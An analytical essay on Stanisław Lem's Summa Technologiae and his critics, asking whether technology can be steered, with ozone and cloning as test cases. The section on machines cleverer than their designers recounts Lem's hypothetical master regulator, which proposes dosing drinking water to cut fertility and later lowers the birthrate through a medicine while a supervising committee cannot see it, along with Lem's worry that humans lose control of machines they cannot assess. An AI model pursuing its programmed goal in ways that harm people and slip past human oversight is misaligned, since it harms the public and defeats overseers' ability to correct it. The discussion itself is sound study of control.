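He also gives the example of cybernetics itself, which he says people have to develop because science is probably about to hit an "information barrier". In the fourth chapter, he describes science as a channel that carries information about the world to a civilization. Any channel has a limited capacity, and societies have widened this one by adding scientists. More scientists produce more results, and following up those results takes still more scientists. According to Lem, the number of scientists doubles every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty. The number of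 scientists therefore grows eightfold each time discoveries double, until there is nobody left to recruit.

Lem expects growth to slow within thirty to seventy years, and says that at the then-current pace everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty. That estimate is too short. Doubling every ten years multiplies the number of scientists by 32 in fifty years, so there would have had to be about a hundred million scientists already in 1964. Starting from three million, it would take about a century. Lem is still right that there is a limit, because the number of scientists can't exceed the population.

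After that, people would have to neglect whole fields of research without knowing what they were missing. Lem compares this to buying half the tickets in a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, and warns that all the prizes might be in the other half. Half the tickets would almost certainly win about half the prizes, so the real risk is missing a single discovery as important as penicillin.

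"Has to" is too strong for this example, because Lem describes a civilization that fails to get past the barrier, gives up one field after another and ends up crippled. He calls this a defeat, but it is a possible outcome. People have to develop cybernetics only in the sense that a chess player has to move a threatened queen. Other options exist, though the stage a civilization has reached can make them all unattractive.

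### Who judges the judges?

Lem thinks the view of technology as a neutral tool "only works as a brief introduction", because technology "constructs us and our views", including views about right and wrong. He states the neutral-tool view so fluently that readers can easily think he supports it.

It does so partly through the social systems that grow up around it. In the first chapter Lem also blames the pace of change. When children's lives no longer repeat those of their parents, the old have little useful advice for the young, and he thinks this weakens the processes that keep customs and norms stable.

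Lem believes technology can also act on morality directly, but his evidence is mostly imaginary, such as the thought experiment about reviving the dead. He concedes that technology's influence on emotions and personality is still an "empty class", which future inventions will fill. Mechanical ventilators soon provided a better example of technology acting on morality. They could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and from the late 1960s doctors and lawmakers in many countries revised the definition of death, which changed what counts as killing a patient.

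Lem concludes that no moral system stands outside history. He says that people today are close to the Sumerians, but that the morality of the Levallois people, toolmakers of the Old Stone Age, would terrify us. He can't know this, because they left stone tools but no record of their opinions. He still allows people to judge other periods, and remarks that they have always made judgments that go beyond their own position.

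With a thermostat, someone outside the mechanism chooses the temperature. Lem's point is that the people who would steer technology are not outside it, because they grew up with its effects and have got used to them. This is a more serious difficulty for steering than the lack of a plan.

### Four separate claims

Lem's arguments bear on four claims that are easy to confuse: that no one planned the course of technology, that no one could have foreseen it, that no one can stop it, and that technology shapes the values people use to judge it.

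The text best supports the claim that technology has developed unplanned, at least in the past. Lem says that civilization was not part of anyone's plan "at least until the end of the nineteenth century". The book came from a country with a planned economy, and the date lets readers suppose that socialist planners had since taken charge, though Lem never says so. Majewski thinks Lem avoided predictions about society partly because they would have brought him into conflict with the official ideology, and perhaps with the censor.

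"Unforeseeable" describes many particular inventions and their effects, partly because fields keep influencing each other in unexpected ways. It fits less well with Lem's view that the overall course of technology was typical. An observer who had watched a hundred other planets might have predicted the general course from heat to electricity, even if they couldn't have predicted Edison.

Lem's text mostly contradicts the idea that technology is unstoppable. He writes that people can "without a doubt" speed up technoevolution or slow it down, and he thinks some societies blocked it altogether. He even imagines people halting automation to save human jobs. He considers this a peculiar way to use one's freedom, but that objection hardly proves they couldn't do it.

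The critic Małgorzata Szpakowska, whom Majewski quotes, calls technoevolution "external, independent and unavoidable", but she is describing how it looks to an individual, who can't abolish the car as a parliament might. Majewski goes further and says that Lem was convinced of the absolute independence of science and technology from everything outside them. That is hard to reconcile with the passage on feudalism, where the structure of society determines whether technology takes off at all. Still, a society that unknowingly blocks technology isn't steering its course.

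The claim about values is convincing if it means only that technology influences them. If technology determined people's values completely, it would be hard to explain the critics whose accusations Lem reports, since they grew up with the same machines as everyone else.

### Evolution with a breeder

The comparison with evolution leaves room for human control. Nobody is in charge of natural selection, but people have steered evolution for thousands of years by breeding animals. Robert Bakewell, an eighteenth-century English farmer, wanted sheep that fattened quickly. He chose which rams and ewes to mate, bred close relatives together to fix the traits he liked, and produced the sheep he wanted. The process involved variation, inheritance and selection, and Bakewell directed the selection towards his goal.

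Lem accepts this in principle. Late in the *Summa* he discusses "marriage machines", which would gradually change the human species by advising people whom to marry. He objects that they might need thousands of years, since they could only bring evolution up to its own maximum speed, but he doesn't say they would fail. So the likeness between technology and evolution cannot by itself show that technology is out of control.

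It also doesn't show that anyone is in control. Bakewell owned his flock but was not part of it, and the sheep had no influence on what he wanted. Nobody owns technology as a whole, and the people who select it disagree with one another and depend on the things they are selecting. Breeders also get results they never wanted. For example, breeding bulldogs for flat faces produced dogs that have trouble breathing, which illustrates Lem's splitting of goals.

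### Relative freedom

Lem thought people could begin to plan the course of technology, though they never had before. He writes that the "preregulation era" is coming to an end, because people have learned from growing complexity that regulation is their next great task. In his third chapter he observes that taming nature is easier than regulating society on a global scale, so social development tends to lag behind technology. But he doubts that this lag is the same size for every civilization. If it can vary, people may be able to reduce it.

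Regulation in this sense would keep technology within bounds, but a civilization would still have to decide where to go. Lem thinks it could gain some freedom to choose, as an individual can, but only after meeting elementary needs such as food, clothing and health so thoroughly that they become as invisible as air. Then it would face the question "What now?" He does not think endless consumption is a good answer, because he expects it to lead quickly to spiritual stagnation.

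Lem rules out absolute freedom, whether that means being able to choose anything or having machines that do everything for people. A civilization that no longer had to worry about hunger would still choose from a limited set of options, and what had looked like freedom would soon seem ordinary. It would then face another limited choice at the next level.

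## Can technology be steered? Lem's answer and his critics

Lem gives his advice on dangerous technology in one sentence of his first chapter: "The only way to deal with technology is with another technology." Just before it, he says that he does not trust promises or assurances based on "so-called humanism". Anyone who learned to switch stars on and off could also burn up inhabited planets, and he doesn't expect good intentions to prevent that.

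He adds that people know more about their dangerous tendencies than they did a century ago, will know still more in another hundred years, and will then use that knowledge. Zylinska, in her introduction to Lem's book, finds this ominous and takes him to mean that people will use their knowledge for harm as well as good. But the knowledge is about dangerous tendencies, so he may equally mean that people will learn to restrain them. That reading fits better with the advice just before it.

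Lem means this advice to cover much more than fitting a filter to a dirty chimney. When he repeats it in his fifth chapter, he explains that people have to learn to copy nature until they know its limits as a designer. Only then can they work out a strategy that serves their own goals. For example, a surgeon who could grow a new kidney would have a second option besides removing the diseased one.

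The obvious worry is that every new ability has side effects. Lem imagines doctors curing a sick man with an artificial heart that sits on a small trolley and is connected to him by a flexible pipe. The man lives, but he has to take the trolley everywhere. Lem admits the picture is nonsensical, but he uses it to show that a complete cure has a drawback, which usually comes as a surprise.

### Steering the growth of knowledge

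Lem wants civilization to regulate even the growth of knowledge. In a passage that Konior translates, he warns that each success opens up so much new territory that people may overlook something more valuable in the long run. If they can't regulate this growth, he argues, chance will play a growing part in what happens next. He wants civilization to gain "the freedom for strategic development maneuvers". In his view, the problem had already begun in the 1960s, when rocketry and atomic physics attracted so many experts that other fields suffered.

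Planning can only move the coming shortage of scientists from one field to another, so Lem looks for a way to increase the total capacity of science. He describes the coming information barrier as a game against nature that a civilization can lose, draw or win. A civilization that loses may have to limit births or people's choice of profession as well as research. A civilization draws if it shuts itself inside an artificial world and produces its own information there.

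To win, a civilization would have to obtain knowledge without passing it through any brain, human or electronic. Lem calls this "information farming" and models it on the way species accumulate information in their genes. Artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, he says, because their number can't grow forever either. He admits that information farming sounds "entirely make-believe", though people might need it within decades.

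### Machines cleverer than their designers

Lem also discusses a nearer prospect, the "intelligence amplifier" proposed by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A crane adds strength while its driver keeps control, and Ashby's machine would add to a person's thinking in a similar way. Lem calculates that if it multiplied intelligence as much as industrial machines multiply strength, it would have an IQ of 10,000. The figure means little, since IQ scores only compare people with one another, but it gives an idea of the ambition.

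Lem thinks nobody could write a detailed program for such a machine, because the program would limit its intelligence in advance. Engineers would have to build it as a "black box", a device people can use without knowing how it reaches its results. The human brain already works like this, since a man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mechanics of the jump.

These machines would be "cleverer" than the people who designed them, but Lem insists that this "does not yet mean 'rebellious.'" He considers the revolt of the machines an old myth about Satan, retold in technical terms. Past a certain complexity, machines might develop something like a personality, but one very unlike a human's. He expects dangers that nobody can yet imagine. In his view, a machine would have no egoism or desire for power, because only persons have those. Even if he is right, such a machine could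 do a great deal of harm, as his own examples show.

The first is a steelworks designed by Stafford Beer, a pioneer of cybernetics in business. An electronic "brain" would keep the works running through every change in prices, supplies and demand, while a board of owners made the most general decisions. Lem objects that the brain would still make moral decisions, for instance by laying off workers. It might also do its job so well that it bankrupted every competitor and ruined the country's economy.

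Lem then imagines a master regulator in charge of all such machines, with orders to maintain the standard of living. It calculates that the population is growing too fast and proposes adding a chemical to the drinking water that makes women less fertile. Its designers foresaw this kind of proposal, so they required it to publish its plans and gave a human committee the power to stop them, which the committee uses to reject the chemical.

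Later the regulator finds that the birthrate falls where people take a certain medicine for tooth decay, and reports this to the committee. The committee's scientists test the medicine on animals and find nothing wrong. But the medicine causes a mutation that reduces fertility only in combination with a second mutation, caused by a baldness medicine that the test animals weren't given. The regulator then promotes the tooth medicine, in line with its program, and the birthrate falls without anyone knowing why, even though the regulator has hidden nothing.

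Lem concludes that societies should use such machines to study social problems, while decisions "should always remain in human hands". One of his reasons is that goals change, so a regulator that suits the society that built it might later come into conflict with it.

By the end of the chapter, Lem is much less confident that this would work. As economies grow more complex, the people supervising the machines will need other machines to check the results. If two machines disagree, the supervisor can do little more than toss a coin. Lem considers a law against building coordinating machines whose results people can't assess, but dismisses it as "pure fiction" because economic needs would force people to build them anyway. People could always reject a machine's advice, but after several painful lessons they might obey like a well-behaved child, and would then hardly be steering even though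 they still made every final decision.

Lem himself raises a serious objection to his remedy. If people can control technology only with machines they don't understand, they gain that control by losing control over the machines.

Lem also describes gnostic machines, which would produce theories too complicated for people to grasp. Konior thinks deep learning, the method behind most present-day AI, arguably already provides such machines. Her main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins although its inner workings remain obscure. AlphaFold illustrates the obscurity well but the problem of control less well, because biologists can check its predictions in the laboratory, whereas nobody can run a national economy twice to find out whether the machine's advice was better.

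### An ideologist of technocracy?

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed the *Summa* in 1964 and called Lem an ideologist of "scientist technocracy". "Scientist" here refers to scientism, the belief that science can settle every question worth asking, and technocracy is rule by technical experts.

Much in the book supports the charge. In the section "On Restraint", Lem mainly recommends restraint in asking questions that have no definite answer, such as why the world exists, rather than restraint in developing technology. He admires a figure he calls the Designer, for whom "real" means the same as "useful". If people stop asking what life is for, they are left with questions about how to do things, and engineers are the people to answer those. Lem also remarks, probably as a joke, that scientists still need to "cultivate" rulers who will pay for the search for extraterrestrials,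 which gives scientists the job of educating rulers.

Still, the story of the tooth medicine suggests that Lem was not a convinced technocrat. He rejects rule by machines partly because people want to choose the kind of society they live in, even if a machine could run it more smoothly.

Lem replied to Kołakowski by comparing himself to a man in a dinghy, who must use his oars and sail. The comparison is modest, since the man does not command the sea, but he would be foolish to put down his oars just because he didn't choose the current. It works well as a defense against the charge of worshipping technology, but not against the charge of technocracy, because the man is alone in the boat. Forty people who wanted to land in different places would have to decide who steered, and a better sail would not help them do that.

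Majewski similarly objects that the book hangs in a "social vacuum", without institutions or politics. He reads it as a utopian project in which humanity takes over its own biological evolution, and argues that it assumes people are rational. Lem's remarks on planning research support Majewski's objection. When there are too few scientists, somebody has to decide which fields to abandon. Lem writes that the question of who decides "pales into insignificance", because anyone may choose wrongly. But a defense ministry and a health ministry would make different mistakes, and voters can remove a government that makes bad ones.

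Lem does not ignore politics entirely. When he gives his committee the power to stop the regulator, he asks whose interests the committee would represent. He suggests that an American committee would block free health care, much as opponents had blocked President Kennedy's plans. The question is a good one, but he does not pursue it.

Historians of technology have objected more generally that talk of technology's own evolution hides the people who make the decisions. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of automatic machine tools in the United States, gives an example. After the Second World War, engineers could automate a lathe by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back, or by having programmers in an office write the instructions. The second method became standard, and Noble argued that this had much to do with Air Force money and with managers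 who wanted to take control away from the workers.

In Lem's vocabulary, one species of machine tool displaced another. That description is true but leaves out the managers, who had a choice and stood to gain from it. Lem could answer that he is interested in the combined effect of thousands of such decisions, which no manager planned. Even so, anyone who wants to change the direction of technology needs to know who makes these decisions.

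### Carried along

Some readers think Lem leaves little room for steering. His remarks on dependence support Szpakowska's view that the individual can't avoid technoevolution. A medieval city needed only water and food, Lem writes, but a modern one becomes a nightmare when the electricity fails, as in Manhattan's blackout. A patient with a pacemaker owes his life to it and needs a regular supply of batteries. He may dislike the industry that makes them, but he can't do without it. Dependence limits governments too, since a country can't switch off its old power stations before building new ones.

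Konior doubts that even humanity as a whole controls technology. She calls the idea of technology as an obedient tool for social change a "convenient delusion". She distinguishes functional technologies, such as medicines and weapons, which people use to help or harm one another, from existential technologies, which change what people are. Her main example of an existential technology is language, which transformed memory, thought and the sense of self, although nobody could have debated beforehand whether to adopt it.

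She also argues that values drift. The sociologist Max Weber described how Protestants saved money because they despised luxury, and so helped create the conditions for consumer capitalism. If technology changes people's values, they may reach the future their ancestors wanted and find it repellent. This is a strong argument against planning the next thousand years, but a much weaker one against trying to avoid a disaster in the next twenty, because people's values are unlikely to change enough in that time for them to welcome the disaster.

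Some passages that Konior quotes from Lem also suggest more control than she allows. Lem wants civilization to be able to "steer its own path", and he says that anyone who gains the power to make decisions "will bear the burden of responsibility". Holding people responsible would make little sense if they had no influence over the result.

In her introduction to Lem's book, Zylinska argues that laws, moral codes and political systems can prevent harmful uses of technology. The main problem she sees is that they usually come too late because science develops so fast.

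### Lem's growing disappointment

Lem returned to the *Summa* in two later essays. Zylinska says he wrote "Twenty Years Later" in 1982 for the book's fourth edition, which must be the Polish edition of 1984. In "Thirty Years Later" (1991) he answered Kołakowski's review again. According to her introduction to Lem's book, he used these essays to show how many of his predictions had come true, citing, for example, early virtual reality headsets. He was also sad that the book "sank without a trace". Citing the headsets was a fair reply to anyone who had thought his inventions impossible, but it has no bearing on whether he was a technocrat.

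By the 1990s Lem was gloomier about what people did with technology. In a 1994 interview with the critic Peter Swirski, which Zylinska quotes, he said that inherited forms of ethics were "rapidly becoming impotent" and that the result was a "man without conscience". His 1999 essay collection *Bomba megabitowa* (The Megabit Bomb) takes its title from his old section on the information barrier, and many of its essays are about the internet.

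Konior traces Lem's pessimism to his experience of war, the Holocaust and communist rule, as well as to his view of evolution. But Lem had lived through the war and Stalinism before he wrote the *Summa*, so they can't fully explain why he became more pessimistic afterwards. He had never trusted good intentions, but in 1964 he still seems to have hoped that people with more freedom to choose would use it sensibly, and this hope apparently weakened.

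### Ozone and cloning

Two cases from after 1964 allow a rough test of his remedy. Around 1928 the American chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Unlike earlier refrigerants, they didn't catch fire or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out nearly all use of CFCs.

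Companies replaced one chemical with another and people kept their refrigerators, much as Lem recommended, but governments had to create the demand for the substitutes. Many of these were not ready for the market in 1987, and chemical companies had a much stronger reason to develop them once limits were coming. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and richer countries later paid into a fund to help poorer ones change over.

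Lem could reply that a treaty is a technology under his broad definition. But then his advice is only to deal with technology by some means. The advice is more interesting, but less accurate, if he means technology in the ordinary sense.

The ozone case also has its version of the heart on a trolley, because many of the replacements were hydrofluorocarbons, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to agree to reduce those too. Zylinska's point about timing is partly right here, since the treaty came almost sixty years after the invention, but it was early enough for the ozone layer to begin recovering. Governments achieved something closer to regulation than to steering, because people went on refrigerating food as before and only the chemicals changed.

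People have held back from human reproductive cloning even though they had no substitute for it. Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. Within a year the Council of Europe had opened a treaty against cloning human beings for signature, and many countries passed their own bans. Unusually, they set these ethical limits before the technology was in use on people. Governments at the United Nations failed to agree on a binding worldwide ban because they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Chinese researchers announced the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method in 2018, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

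Lem had discussed something similar in his fifth chapter, where he considers growing an artificial brain from a human egg. He expects ethical objections, so he suggests copying the egg's genetic information and leaving the egg alone. If people object to that too, he says, engineers can write the information on paper and build new chromosomes from it. He treats moral objections much as an engineer treats technical obstacles, by finding a way around them.

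That would not have worked for cloning. Many of the objections concerned the child, who might be born with severe defects or grow up as a copy of someone else, and these objections apply wherever the chromosomes come from. Governments banned cloning instead, and so far the bans have largely worked.

But cloning was fairly easy to give up. The Scottish team made 277 attempts to get one lamb, and most infertile couples had other ways of having children. No army and hardly any companies stood to gain from cloned babies. The restraint was also narrow, since scientists in several countries went on to clone human embryos for stem cell research. The case shows that people can refuse a possible technology without inventing another to replace it, but refusing one that promised large profits or a military advantage would be much harder.
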